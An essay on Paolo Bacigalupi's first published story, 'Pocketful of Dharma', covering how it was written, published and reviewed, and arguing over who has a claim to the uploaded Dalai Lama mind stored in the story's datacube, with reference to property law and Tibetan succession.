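# Paolo Bacigalupi's "Pocketful of Dharma": an uploaded mind as contested property

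## How the story came to be written and published

"Pocketful of Dharma" was the first published story by the American science fiction writer Paolo Bacigalupi. It appeared in February 1999 in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, which classed it as a novelette, a length between the short story and the novella. In a near-future Chengdu, in southwestern China, a beggar boy comes to hold a small device that supposedly contains the mind of the Dalai Lama, and that powerful people want to possess. Bacigalupi went on to write *The Windup Girl* (2009), a novel that won both the Hugo and the Nebula, science fiction's two main awards. Readers now know him mostly for fiction about drought, engineered crops and exhausted resources rather than uploaded minds.

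In fiction of this kind, an upload is a person's mind copied from the brain into a computer or a storage medium, or the act of copying it. The story's datacube is the portable device that stores the recorded mind. Fantasy Literature's *Pump Six and Other Stories by Paolo Bacigalupi*, a review of his first collection, calls it "a digital storage device". Cyberpunk is the branch of science fiction, dating from the 1980s, that sets advanced computing among criminals, corporations and the urban poor. Its central author is William Gibson, whose novel *Neuromancer* "defined the cyberpunk subgenre", according to Lightspeed's *William Gibson*. Gibson also gave Bacigalupi the advice that led to the story.

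### China and the first novel

Bacigalupi began studying Chinese at Oberlin College in Ohio. The fullest account is *Sci-fi phenom Paolo Bacigalupi has seen the future*, a 2010 profile in the Denver weekly *Westword*. He arrived at college without a subject, wanted a challenge, and picked Chinese because he had heard that it was complicated and because he wanted "something on the fringe a bit". He majored in East Asian Studies. He first visited China not long after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The country felt "very locked down and paranoid" to him, and he wondered whether he had chosen the wrong field. Later visits went better, and an immersion course left him dreaming in Chinese.

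After graduating in 1994, Bacigalupi took a job in China with a Chinese company that advised foreign corporations on entering the new private sector. It is not quite clear how long he stayed. Westword says the job lasted a few months, while *Paolo Bacigalupi* (2007), a short biography in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, says he returned to the United States in 1996. A newer Locus biography, also titled *Paolo Bacigalupi* (December 2024), dates his next job, at an early web development company in Boston, to 1996, which fits a shorter stay.

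Bacigalupi thought his time in China had changed how he saw things. In *A Conversation with Paolo Bacigalupi*, a 2004 interview on the literary blog Mumpsimus, he described a "double vision" that comes from living away from one's own country. After he returned, he kept noticing squirrels in a park, seeing them as awful rodents and wondering why nobody had put down traps. He said travel also shows that larger assumptions are local, including ideas about what is fair and what a human life is worth. He was speaking of his writing in general, but the remark suits "Pocketful of Dharma", in which different people see very different things in the same datacube.

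Bacigalupi began writing in Boston, in his spare time, by working through the exercises in Robert J. Ray's guide *The Weekend Novelist*. The exercises became a novel. He made it science fiction because he had grown up reading the genre, from Robert Heinlein's adventures to J. G. Ballard and William Gibson. He set it in China, which gave him a reason to go back for several months of research.

This book never found a publisher. Adams (2008), in *WIRED Science interviews Paolo Bacigalupi*, reproduced a passage in which Bacigalupi placed the novel in a "future China world", more or less the same one as in "Pocketful of Dharma". He called the book entertainment and said it had been fun to write. So he had developed the story's future China in a novel, rather than inventing it just for a plot about an uploaded lama.

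### Gibson's advice and the Telluride workshop

The manuscript kept growing and never seemed finished. By then Bacigalupi had moved to Denver, and when Gibson came to sign books at the Tattered Cover, a bookshop there, Bacigalupi asked him how he had broken into publishing. Gibson said he had written short stories until somebody took him seriously enough to buy a novel. Westword gives no date for the signing, but it must have taken place between the Boston job and the end of 1998.

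Bacigalupi took the answer as an instruction. He bought one copy each of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, *Asimov's* and *Analog*, the three leading American magazines for short science fiction, and read them through. He told Westword he concluded that he needed a story that would "blow people away and do more than these do". In a 2008 interview with Charles Tan, he similarly advised new writers to write something better than what the magazines are printing, so good that the editor, whose job is to reject it, forgets to.

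He then wrote a story, which Westword called "Gibsonesque", about a datacube that contains the consciousness of the Dalai Lama. He took the draft to a workshop in Telluride, Colorado, where two established writers, the novelist Elizabeth Hand and the critic John Clute, read it. Both were enthusiastic but pointed out cyberpunk clichés. Bacigalupi revised the story and sold it to *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*.

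Westword does not list the clichés they meant, and without the draft nobody can tell how much of the original survived. The episode does show that the story started as an imitation of an existing style, by a writer who had just met his hero, and that experienced readers recognized the imitation at once. Unlike the Dalai Lama, the slum, the stolen-looking piece of hardware and the rich people hunting for it were stock material by the late 1990s.

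The two main accounts differ slightly on the order of events. In 2004 Bacigalupi said that he wrote the story "at the same time" as the novel, and he did not mention Gibson. According to the 2010 profile, he wrote it after years of work on the novel and as a direct result of the signing. Both can be true, since the novel was still unfinished when he met Gibson and he looked for an agent only later. Two years before the profile, Tan had already quoted a *Wired Science* interview in which Bacigalupi credited Gibson with turning him towards short fiction, so the profile is not the only evidence of Gibson's role.

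### Publication in 1999

The magazine, then in its fiftieth year, gave Bacigalupi a strong debut by putting his first sale on the cover and at the front of the issue. The contents page, Fantasy & Science Fiction's *February 1999* (1999), lists "Pocketful of Dharma" first of the issue's two novelettes and credits Michael Garland with a cover painted for the story. The story starts on page 4, according to the annual index, Fantasy & Science Fiction's *Index to Volumes 96 & 97, January-December 1999*. That same year Bacigalupi published an essay at *Salon* about his experiences in China.

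Readers noticed the story, but it was not a favourite. *Locus* polls its subscribers and other readers every year on the best work in the field, and Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2000* lists "Pocketful of Dharma" 23rd among 27 novelettes from 1999. Greg Egan's "Border Guards" and Stephen Baxter's "Huddle" tied for first. The database is a reliable source for the ranking because the foundation behind *Locus* shares its copyright. Bacigalupi's full record there, Science Fiction Awards Database's *Paolo Bacigalupi*, lists no Hugo or Nebula nomination for the story.

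The second half of Gibson's plan, using the short story to sell the novel, failed. Bacigalupi found an agent, who sent the China novel to editors without success. In *Interview with Paolo Bacigalupi* (Mohanraj, 2020), he recalled that one editor liked the writing and much else about the book but found it "way too dark". He had thought that making the book as good as possible would be enough. Eventually a publisher made a low offer. The agent warned him that a publisher paying so little would print few copies, do no promotion and let the book disappear, and that he would then have to start again under a pseudonym. He turned the offer down.

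### Harlan Ellison's telephone call

Around this time, Harlan Ellison phoned Bacigalupi while he was mopping his floor. Ellison, a prominent and combative figure in American science fiction since the 1950s, had just read "Pocketful of Dharma". Bacigalupi has described the call at least twice, in 2004 and in 2010, and the versions agree on the main points. Ellison went through what was wrong with the story and then told Bacigalupi to get out of science fiction.

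The two accounts of Ellison's call differ somewhat in tone. In the Mumpsimus interview, Bacigalupi described "a solid thump on the head" about problems Ellison saw in the story, followed by a speech along the lines of save yourself while there is still time. The Westword version is longer and warmer. In it, Ellison criticised the story line by line, in excruciating detail, and remarked that the name Bacigalupi sounded like a pseudonym or a joke. He said of the genre, "Don't get stuck in it like I got stuck in it," and hung up. The Westword reporter inferred that Ellison had been impressed, which is fair, since a famous writer seldom calls a stranger to correct a story he thinks worthless. Neither account includes any of Ellison's specific corrections, and the faults that a skilled reader found at the Telluride workshop are also missing from the record.

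Bacigalupi followed the advice, partly because his science fiction novel was not selling. Over the next four years he wrote three more novels outside the genre: a historical novel set in China, a literary novel about the landscape around Paonia in western Colorado, and a mystery that moves from Hong Kong to Colorado. Publishers rejected all three. He attributed the rejections less to the books' quality than to the difficulty of fitting them into a market category, though he also remembered an editor who wrote, "As a mother, this story disturbs me."

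Counting the China novel, Bacigalupi had written four unsold books. He gave the same number to Tan and to Heermann (2009), in *Author Interview Series #53*, where he said that the books had taught him a lot and that he would probably never publish any of them. In the conversation with Mohanraj, recorded in 2019, he said there were five. He may have been including *The Windup Girl*, which several large houses turned down before a small press took it, or he may have misremembered.

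### Back to short fiction

By 2002 he had more or less given up on novels. He kept writing because he liked the work, and he went back to short stories because, as he told Westword, "the one spot where I'd had any success at all was that short story". "Pocketful of Dharma" was his only evidence that anybody would pay for his fiction. In the 2004 interview he put it more cheerfully, saying that after three books in other genres he found he liked writing science fiction quite a lot.

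His next published story was "The Fluted Girl", which the same magazine ran in June 2003. It concerns sisters whose patron has had their bodies remade into musical instruments. The first version followed the patron, Belari. Bacigalupi hated it when he finished it, but saw that the girls were the most interesting thing in it and rewrote the whole story from their point of view. He was so embarrassed by the result that he spent a month waiting for an insulting rejection from the editor, Gordon Van Gelder, and doubted that he would have dared to try another magazine if it had come. Van Gelder bought the story. According to Mumpsimus, more best-of-the-year anthologies reprinted it than any other story of 2003, and both *Locus* biographies date his wider reputation from it rather than from his debut.

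VanderMeer's *Paolo Bacigalupi and Pump Six* includes part of a 2008 interview in which Bacigalupi called "Pocketful of Dharma" his first short story sale, from a time "when I was just figuring out how to tell a story". In Lightspeed's *The Redemption of Paolo Bacigalupi*, he said that in his first few stories he was trying to write something that functioned, with characters who interact in an interesting way and an ending that more or less satisfies. He began to feel his way towards larger ideas with "The Fluted Girl", but didn't deliberately set out to write about an idea until "The People of Sand and Slag" (2004).

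By his own account, Bacigalupi did not write "Pocketful of Dharma" from a worked-out position on uploads or property. Anything the story offers on who may own a mind therefore has to come from the situation he invented and from what the characters say and do about the datacube. A writer who is only trying to make a plot work can still set up a hard case, perhaps more easily than one who already knows the answer he wants.

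### Reprints and a late award

The story came back into print in 2008, when Night Shade Books, a small San Francisco press, published *Pump Six and Other Stories*. The press approached Bacigalupi, who had wanted a collection for some time; he told Tan that it was depressing to send people to lost back issues when they asked to read his work. The book holds everything he had published up to then plus one new story, in chronological order, so "Pocketful of Dharma" comes first. The collection won that year's *Locus* award in its category, and presumably many more people have read the story there than in the magazine.

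Its second reprint was for teenagers. Tobias S. Buckell and Joe Monti included it in *Diverse Energies*, an anthology of dystopian fiction for young adults. The contributor Liu (2012), in *Diverse Energies*, posted the table of contents in advance, and it gives the title as "A Pocket Full of Dharma". The catalogue entry, Big Sky Library's *Diverse Energies*, has the same spelling and dates the first edition to October 2012, from Tu Books. (Westword uses a third form, "A Pocketful of Dharma". They are all the same story.)

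The story has won one award, Japan's Seiun Award for best translated short story, in 2013, fourteen years after the magazine first printed it. Members of Japan's annual science fiction convention vote on the Seiun Awards, and they chose Hiroshi Kaneko's translation of "Pocketful of Dharma" for Hayakawa Publishing, according to Anime News Network's *Bodacious Space Pirates, Inherit the Stars Win at Japan Sci-Fi Con* (2013). The losing nominees listed in Science Fiction Awards Database's *Seiun Awards 2013* include "The Tamarisk Hunter", one of the drought stories that had made Bacigalupi well known in the intervening years.

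## What happens in the story and how critics judged it

Wang Jun, the beggar boy in "Pocketful of Dharma", lives from day to day in misery. A plague has orphaned him, as Abigail Nussbaum notes in her review of *Pump Six and Other Stories* for the online science fiction and fantasy magazine Strange Horizons. He comes from the provinces and has a physical disability, according to *The New New Thing* (2013), a blog essay on the story.

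### The old city and the new one

A giant luxury building is growing in the middle of Chengdu, a living structure with a spongy exterior, among people who are coated in soot and smoke every day. Jo Walton's *Now cheer me up again* (2009), a review for the publisher's website Tor.com, describes something larger, a whole new city towering over the old one. Critics call this kind of fiction biopunk because biotechnology replaces the computing of cyberpunk. The building anticipates Bacigalupi's later work, much of which is biopunk. The datacube comes from the Gibson novels he grew up on.

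At one point Wang Jun climbs down the outside of the building. *The New New Thing* is lukewarm about most of the story but calls this image "worth the price of admission". The climb also shows the boy's place in the new city. He can cling to the outside, but the rooms inside are for other people, and he returns to the smoke when he reaches the ground.

### How the datacube reaches him

Summaries differ on how Wang Jun gets the datacube. In *Post 319* (2011), an entry on a librarian's reading blog, somebody gives him the task of delivering it. In *Review of "Pump Six and Other Stories" by Paolo Bacigalupi* (2012), on the blog Speculiction, he gets it after a run-in with a gang of thugs. Kat Hooper, a reviewer at Fantasy Literature, writes only that he "finds" it.

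These versions may be closer than they look. Thugs could easily force a powerless boy to make a delivery, and a reviewer summarizing the story in one sentence might use "finds" for almost any way of getting hold of something. The delivery version is the most specific, but none of the three has enough detail to show which is right. The difference matters somewhat because a courier is holding something for someone else, whereas a boy who picks up a lost object has no obligation to anyone in particular.

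Wang Jun discovers that the cube holds the personality and memories of the Dalai Lama, the most prominent teacher in Tibetan Buddhism, and that somebody will probably use it as a bargaining chip with China. *The New New Thing* connects the bargaining to a trade commission and names four parties who want the cube: the Chinese authorities, Tibetan rebels, American businessmen and the triads, which are Chinese criminal syndicates. Wang Jun is a pawn among them and doesn't understand the larger struggle. Readers mostly see events through his eyes, so they don't get a very clear view of it either.

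### What is inside

The accounts also disagree about the state of the recorded mind. *The New New Thing* calls it a "frozen personality", which suggests a recording that does nothing until somebody plays it. TV Tropes' fan-written wiki entry *Pump Six and Other Stories* names the mind Naed Delhi and says it has spent years awake in a featureless void, aware of time passing but without sensations or company until somebody outside makes contact.

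TV Tropes lists this under "And I Must Scream", its heading for characters who are conscious, trapped and unable to act. The phrase comes from the title of a 1967 story by Harlan Ellison, who telephoned Bacigalupi to harshly criticize "Pocketful of Dharma". Anybody can edit TV Tropes, so it is weak evidence on a fine point. Still, its description is more detailed than the blog's single adjective, "frozen", which the blogger may have used loosely to mean "stuck".

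Tibetan Buddhists hold that a Dalai Lama is reborn after death, and that the child they recognise as the rebirth inherits the office. In either version, this mind cannot be reborn while the cube stores it. TV Tropes treats that as the worst part of the captivity, because the captivity has no natural end.

Wang Jun seems to feel some kinship with the mind in the cube, and *The New New Thing* suggests that his own hellish existence may be the reason. This fits the rest of the plot, in which both are alone and have become useful to powerful people who do not care what happens to them afterwards.

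### Keep it or destroy it

The boy then has to decide whether to keep the cube or destroy it, which would release the Dalai Lama's soul for rebirth. *Post 319* discusses this choice at the greatest length and argues that either option could appeal to someone with so little. Destroying the cube would let him know that he did the right thing in a society where others behave worse, while keeping it would give him something that nobody else can have, however rich.

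The blogger thinks the second pull is stronger. Poor people in Bacigalupi's worlds tend to stay poor, so Wang Jun has no other way to prove his worth. Destroying the cube might make him a better person, but he would have nothing left to show anyone or to remind himself with. The blogger compares the cube to an engagement ring, a sports car or a piece of paper that stands for years of study, and asks readers whether they could give up their own equivalent.

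This explains well why a destitute child might cling to the cube, and the two cities make the explanation more persuasive. Wang Jun will never own a room in the living building, but with the cube in his pocket he is, in one odd respect, better off than the people who do, because they could buy nearly anything except another Dalai Lama.

Part of the argument is less convincing. Wang Jun risks bringing all four parties down on himself if he shows the cube to anybody, so it can hardly prove his worth to other people. He can only know privately that he has it, just as he could know privately that he had destroyed it. The comparison with rings and cars also ignores that the cube holds a mind, which has an interest in whether its owner lets it go.

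*Post 319* also does not mention selling the cube, though a beggar would surely think of it. Speculiction describes the cube as an object that could make the boy rich or get him killed. That danger may make a sale less attractive than it sounds, because a child with no protector can do little to make a triad or a government pay him when it could simply take the cube.

### The ending

Reviewers mostly don't reveal the ending. *Post 319* opens with a spoiler warning but leaves out which option Wang Jun chooses. Hooper praises the "ambiguous ending" without describing it. These accounts don't match perfectly, since the first implies that he does choose. Both would be compatible with a story in which he acts but the consequences stay open, or one in which the last page leaves even the act in doubt.

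An open ending would be mild compared with those of Bacigalupi's later stories. TV Tropes counts most endings in the collection as outright defeats, and mentions reviewers who joke about a "Paolo Bacigalupi plot template" in which hope appears shortly before something crushes it. In "The Calorie Man" (2005), for instance, an old geneticist recreates fertile seed in a world where companies sell only sterile crops. Company guards then happen to search the boat he is on, he dies, and the computer with his data falls overboard.

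### Second-hand cyberpunk

The most common complaint about "Pocketful of Dharma" is that much of it is familiar. *The New New Thing* calls it "arch-cyberpunk", down to the personality recorded on a tiny cube, and describes it as a pleasant diversion that offers little in plot or character. Speculiction described it as highly reminiscent of a Gibson novel "without the style" and rated it solid but unspectacular. Both reviews appeared more than a decade after the story was published, when cyberpunk had aged further, but readers at the Telluride workshop had raised the same objection to the draft.

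The plot largely bears this out, including the unimportant character who ends up holding what everybody wants. *The New New Thing* goes further and calls the cube a MacGuffin, the film-maker's term for an object that sets the characters chasing one another and whose exact nature hardly matters. The term fits the pursuers' side of the story, since they might behave in much the same way over stolen blueprints, but the cube's nature does matter to Wang Jun. He agonises over whether to smash it for its own good, a choice he faces only because it holds a person who expects to be reborn.

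The critics differ less about the story's faults than about how much a strong idea makes up for them. Stefan Raets, another Fantasy Literature reviewer, also gave a mixed verdict. He found the style of the first two stories in the book "a bit hesitant and uneven" but thought their concepts and surprise twists easily made up for it. Hooper loved the story's premise and called it impressive for a first story.

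### Viewpoint and length

The blog *The New New Thing* criticizes how the story handles point of view. The narration leaves Wang Jun's consciousness only once, and the blogger argues that this exception makes the restriction to his perspective look arbitrary. If Bacigalupi was willing to leave the boy's head once, the blogger reasons, he could have entered other minds too and made the stakes clearer.

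The narrow viewpoint can be defended, but only if the narration keeps to it. A reader who knows no more than Wang Jun first sees the cube as he does, as a small object that frightening people want, and only later as an item in a trade negotiation. The slip out of his viewpoint looks like a beginner's mistake.

Nussbaum, in Strange Horizons, finds the story promising but "unfocused and overlong". *Post 319* puts it at about 24 pages. Hooper wanted Bacigalupi to extend it into a novel, which he had already partly done in his unsold China novel. The two reactions are compatible, since a story that is too long for its plot may still need more room to develop its world. Four factions, a living skyscraper and a captive lama are a lot to fit around one boy's decision, and the lack of focus shows even in summary.

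### The comparison with "Yellow Card Man"

Nussbaum compares the story with "Yellow Card Man" (2006), which she considers the best in the collection. Its main character, Tranh, is an ethnic Chinese shipping magnate from Malaysia who lost his fortune and family to ethnic cleansing. He now lives in Bangkok as one of the "yellow card" refugees, named for the colour of their identity papers, whom the Thais regard as pests. Like Wang Jun, he is weak, poor and an unwanted outsider in his city.

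Nussbaum thinks "Pocketful of Dharma" does too little to convey how helpless and hopeless its hero's situation is, whereas she calls the later story a "masterclass" in what poverty does to people. The passage she quotes shows how Bacigalupi had learned to convey this. Tranh has hoarded his coins and slept in a pitch-black stairwell, though he remembers telling his sons to spend money to make money. As a result he is late, smells of the stairwell, and has to wait behind ten other people to drink and wash in brown river water. The scene presents poverty as a series of small decisions spoiled by fear, and it is more painful because Tranh knows better. His terror of losing his last bit of safety eventually drives him to an act that Nussbaum finds both evil and an affirmation of his will to survive.

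The comparison is fair on craft, and Speculiction also picked "Yellow Card Man" as the best story in the book. But the comparison is a little unfair to the earlier story's plot. Tranh's story is about losing power, while Wang Jun is a powerless boy who suddenly has some because he holds an object that governments want. That plot was bound to spend less time on helplessness. Still, his helplessness has to be convincing, or the cube won't seem to mean much to him, so Nussbaum's criticism concerns the most important part of the story.

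Nussbaum found many of the later stories manipulative, and her examples include a dog whose owners eat it and a policeman who kills illegal children. Speculiction complained that the collection relies on shock throughout. Neither singles out "Pocketful of Dharma" for these criticisms.

### A future outside America

Walton valued the collection's foreign settings, which the other reviewers mostly took for granted. In *Now cheer me up again* she observed that few of Bacigalupi's futures are American, and her first example of a foreign one is "Pocketful of Dharma." She grouped the collection with *River of Gods*, *Brasyl* and *Air*, novels written in English about the future of the wider world. She found his foreign settings "solidly authentic" and attributed this to his having worked in China and to his wife being Indian. His months of research in China make it more likely that the story's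 setting is accurate, though they don't prove it.

The plot also supports Walton, because it would not work in Denver or London. The reasons the Chinese government and Tibetan rebels have for fighting over a Dalai Lama would make little sense elsewhere, and the choice about rebirth depends on Tibetan belief. When *Diverse Energies* reprinted the story, educators still presented its politics as topical. The anthology's description on TeachingBooks, a website for schools, says the story imagines "current political tensions and technology spinning into a future" with a homeless boy in it.

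## Who claims the recorded mind, and on what grounds

A foreigner has already died over the datacube before the boy Wang Jun knows what it holds. In the opening pages of the German translation, available as a sample from the German library service Onleihe (2012), he sits on a bridge railing before dawn, waiting for a man in white gloves. He turns the smooth blue cube over in his hands and wonders what on it could have led to the foreigner's death. He decides to keep the cube and sell it if the man has not come by the time ten large lumps of polystyrene float past. He counts twenty, thinks about throwing the cube in the water, and at daybreak puts it in a torn pocket, telling himself that the Tibetan would never find it again anyway.

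The scene supports the version in *Post 319*, in which somebody gave the boy a delivery to make. It also shows that his first plan is to sell the item, which that review left out.

### The people who carry it and trade in it

A courier possesses a parcel without owning it. The man in white gloves may have a better claim than the boy, but his claim can only be as good as that of whoever sent him, and the foreigner's death suggests that the cube had changed hands violently at least once. The reader misterjay, reviewing the collection on the book site StoryGraph, calls the cube's contents a "stolen personality". In English and American law, a thief generally cannot pass on ownership he never had. The American businessmen who want the cube could therefore pay a fortune for it without becoming its owners.

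The businessmen may not care whether they rightfully own the cube, since a trade negotiator needs control of a bargaining chip more than good title to it. The cube is useful to them only if somebody else, presumably the Chinese government, wants it badly.

The triads rely on force. In the German sample, Wang Jun looks for a buyer in an amusement arcade and finds Three-Fingers Gao, a gangster who got his name by using three fingers to persuade the head of a company called TexTel to pay ten thousand yuan a month in protection money. The boy offers him a pair of glasses that let the wearer see in the dark and says he found them. Gao's pupils widen, but he pretends not to care and offers twenty. Wang Jun asks for a hundred, then fifty, and Gao still says twenty. If the boy can't get a fair price for the glasses, he has little hope of getting one for a Dalai Lama. Bacigalupi gives the dealers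 and gangsters plenty of power over the cube's price and the boy's safety, but he gives no reason to think that any of them deserves to have the cube.

### The boy who holds it

Wang Jun's claim is stronger than it looks. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The court held that a finder has a right to the thing against everyone except its true owner, and made the goldsmith pay. By that reasoning, a beggar like Wang Jun can rightfully keep the recorded mind from a triad, a corporation and perhaps a government, until someone with a better claim appears.

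Wang Jun has no court to go to. The cube's smoothness reminds him of a tiny red plastic chair he once owned and sat on to beg, until a stronger boy took it. In his experience, people own things only until someone stronger takes them. *The New New Thing*, in its later essay on "The Fluted Girl", treats his climb down the living tower as an act of rebellion, which he begins without knowing whether he will survive. Getting out of reach is about the only way he can defend property.

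The finder's claim weakens once he learns that the cube holds a person. A sweep who found a lost child instead of a jewel would have duties towards the child and no right to sell it. Wang Jun comes partway to this view when he begins to consider what would be good for the mind in the cube. But he gets to decide whether that person should die only because he happens to be holding the cube, which is a poor reason to give him the decision.

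### Why a Dalai Lama is worth seizing

Unlike most political prisoners, a Dalai Lama keeps his political value after he dies, because the office passes by rebirth. Whoever controls which child is identified as the next Dalai Lama has a say in who will lead Tibetan Buddhists for another lifetime.

To find the child recognised as a dead Dalai Lama's reincarnation, senior monks interpret signs and dreams, consult oracles and watch for visions at a sacred lake, Lhamo Latso. Search parties then visit likely children and test them, typically by having them pick out the dead man's belongings from similar objects. The thirteenth Dalai Lama died in December 1933. Tenzin Gyatso, the fourteenth, was born in July 1935 in a farming village in the northeast of the Tibetan plateau, and a search party found him when he was about two. The system is politically vulnerable because regents govern for many years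 between a leader's death and his successor's adulthood, and outsiders can interfere during that time.

The Dalai Lama's following abroad makes him even more valuable. Techgnosis, the website of the American writer Erik Davis, discusses an argument by Donald Lopez, a scholar of Buddhism, that popular Western interest in Tibetan religion considerably increases the Dalai Lama's political influence in the short term. Lopez feared that this interest might eventually harm the cause of independence, since admirers of an idealised Tibet can lose sight of the actual Tibetans and their history. The roles of the businessmen and the trade commission make most sense given this foreign following, because a captured lama unknown in Washington would not help anyone negotiate a trade deal.

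### The Chinese state

Reviewers name the Chinese authorities among the pursuers but don't say exactly what the authorities intend to do with the cube. The German sample gives some idea of the political climate. In the arcade, the gangster Gao is playing a game in which a Chinese soldier fights his way across the mountains of Tibet to crush a rebellion. Monks with sticks kill the soldier when Gao looks away, and a hut on the plateau is made from the skins of dead Chinese troops. Wang Jun knows the game well enough to warn Gao not to go into the hut.

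Outside the story, Beijing bases its claim to approve the next Dalai Lama on political authority and precedent. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor introduced the drawing of lots from a golden urn to choose high lamas. Tibetans used this method for some later Dalai Lamas but not for others, including the fourteenth. Chinese governments cite the urn as evidence that final approval belongs to the central state. Tibetan critics answer that an emperor imposed it, that Tibetans often avoided it, and that an officially atheist party has no standing to certify rebirths.

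Bacigalupi could have drawn on a recent dispute over a lama's rebirth, although he doesn't mention it in any of his interviews about the story. The Panchen Lama is the second most prominent figure in the Dalai Lama's school of Tibetan Buddhism, and by custom each of the two lamas helps recognise the other's rebirth. The tenth Panchen Lama died in 1989. On 14 May 1995 the Dalai Lama announced from exile in India that the successor was Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, a six-year-old boy in Tibet. Chinese authorities took the boy and his family into custody within days, and he has not appeared in public since. That November officials drew lots from the golden urn in Lhasa and installed another boy, Gyaltsen Norbu.

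By the time the story came out in 1999, a government had already seized a small child because of who he was believed to have been in a previous life, so the premise needed hardly any political invention. The motive is also plausible. A state that held the recorded mind could stop the Dalai Lama from being reborn outside its control, and it might try to get the mind to endorse its own candidate. Bacigalupi makes the Chinese authorities powerful enough to be frightening, but he presents releasing the mind for rebirth as the decent alternative to handing over the cube, which leaves little room for a state's right to keep it.

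### What came after 1999

The dispute has since become much more explicit. In 2007 China's religious affairs administration issued Order No. 5, which requires official approval for every reincarnation of a Tibetan lama, and approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, for especially influential ones. It also forbids foreign organisations and individuals to interfere. The magazine printed the story eight years before the order, though readers now may take it for a satire on the rule.

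The Dalai Lama replied in a September 2011 statement on reincarnation. He said that he would leave clear written instructions, and that people should not accept a candidate chosen for political ends by anyone, including the Chinese government. He also said that when he was about ninety he would consult other lamas and the Tibetan public on whether the office should continue. He had said since 1969 that the people concerned should decide this.

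On 2 July 2025, four days before his ninetieth birthday, the Dalai Lama announced that the institution would continue after him. His statement gives the Gaden Phodrang Trust, which he founded, sole authority to recognise his reincarnation, in consultation with the heads of the Tibetan Buddhist traditions. Earlier that year, in his book *Voice for the Voiceless*, he had written that his successor would be born in the free world, outside China. The Chinese government rejected the announcement the same day, and foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the succession must follow the golden urn procedure and have the central government's approval. Two days later the government of India, where the Dalai Lama has lived since 1959, said it takes no position on matters of faith.

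The real dispute over the Dalai Lama's succession could well produce two Dalai Lamas, as there are already two Panchen Lamas. In the story, by contrast, several parties are fighting over one Dalai Lama, and there can be no successor until someone releases his recorded mind.

### The Tibetan side

Tibetans have the strongest institutional claim, but it covers the lama's office and property, not the lama himself. The monks and officials who recognise a rebirth decide who holds the office, who educates the child and who manages the predecessor's estate. A recognised lama commonly inherits his predecessor's property, but he does not inherit the predecessor, and nothing in the tradition gives a search committee ownership of the man whose rebirth it is looking for.

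The Tibetans in the story are rebels, according to *The New New Thing*, and rebels may want something different from what monks want. A movement without a leader would have good reason to keep the cube intact and consult it. It could have the old Dalai Lama's knowledge and authority at once, without searching for a child and waiting twenty years for him to grow up. But the office would have no heir while the cube lasted. A monk who believed the cube was delaying the rebirth would have to argue for breaking it, against his own side's fighters. The reviewer misterjay describes "factions warring for control of religion itself", which fits such a quarrel as well as the one with Beijing.

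Bacigalupi treats the Tibetan side's central belief as true, since the boy's dilemma depends on the idea that destroying the cube would free the Dalai Lama to be reborn, but he doesn't award the cube to the rebels.

### Has the man died?

Whether to keep or break the cube depends on where one thinks the Dalai Lama is. The cube could hold a person's memories and character even if the person had gone elsewhere or ceased to exist.

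The fourteenth Dalai Lama discussed a similar possibility with a group of scientists in 1987, at a meeting recorded in *Gentle Bridges* (1992), edited by Jeremy Hayward and Francisco Varela. He said that consciousness does not arise from matter, because each moment of consciousness comes from an earlier one. But he would not rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the machine became able to support it and the karmic conditions were right. Asked about a great yogi who dies in front of the best computer available, he thought the yogi's consciousness might pass into it, on the same condition, and said that only time would settle the question. He also joked that a scientist who had spent a whole life with computers might be reborn in one.

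On this account, a scanner might record every connection in a lama's brain without moving his consciousness, just as a perfect copy of a diary doesn't move the diarist. So there are at least three ways to understand the datacube.

The Dalai Lama's stream of consciousness may never have entered the cube. In that case he died in the ordinary way, and his successor may already be alive somewhere. The cube would then hold a very detailed record of him, or perhaps a new mind with his memories, and smashing it would release nobody.

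Another reading is that the Dalai Lama's mindstream did enter the cube, and his present life continues there. A review quoted by the publisher Lee & Low describes the story as "about the reincarnation of the Dalai Lama on a portable storage drive". His body may be dead, but he can't be reborn as a human child until his life in the cube ends. The boy's dilemma depends on this reading, because it makes the cube a prison and breaking it a release.

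The tradition allows a third possibility, which would undermine the plot. In the 2011 statement the Dalai Lama explained that an advanced being can produce an emanation, a further embodiment of himself, before he dies, and that a lama may appoint such a successor while still alive. A novelist interviewed in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle recalls hearing that the Dalai Lama was considering this for himself, so that he could choose his successor before China could politicise his death. He later dropped the idea. Presumably a Dalai Lama stored in a cube could also have a successor. The Tibetans could then name a child, and whoever held the cube could no longer use it to block the succession.

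Wang Jun cannot tell which of these is true, and neither could a government laboratory, because the cube might give the same answers to the same questions in all three cases. If he smashes it, he may be freeing a man, killing one, or destroying a recording with nobody inside.

### Only one copy

Digital recordings are usually easy to copy, but the plot works only if nobody copies this one. If copies existed, the triads could sell one to each of the other three parties. The businessmen could not offer the cube as a concession, because the Chinese side could not be sure they hadn't kept a copy. Wang Jun would lose what *Post 319* suggests he might value most, the distinction of having something no rich person can have. The story therefore needs a technical obstacle to copying, or an owner too careful or too devout to make a copy.

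The cube differs from other intelligence prizes because its holder can delay a succession, but he has that power only if he can be sure that no other copy of the Dalai Lama exists. The mind might also know names, safe houses or plans. Such secrets keep some value after copying, since two governments may both hold the plans of a missile and still want to keep them from a third. However, a captured rebel's notebook would be nearly as good a source for them.

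Copying would also complicate the religious question. If a stream of consciousness occupies one cube, duplicating the data either splits the stream or produces a second cube without it. Anyone who wanted to free the Dalai Lama would have to find and destroy every copy, without knowing which ones held the stream.

Copying a conscious mind would not change its situation. Ten conscious copies would each be cheaper to buy than the original, and each would be as badly off. Scarcity explains the price of the cube but has no bearing on whether anybody may own the mind inside.

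### The mind itself

If TV Tropes is right that the recorded mind is awake in its void, then the mind is itself a party to the dispute, and it wants only to get out of the cube or to have somebody to talk to. Its claim would rest on self-ownership, the idea that each person has a right over himself that nobody else can acquire by purchase or capture. John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) has the classic version, in which every man has a property in his own person.

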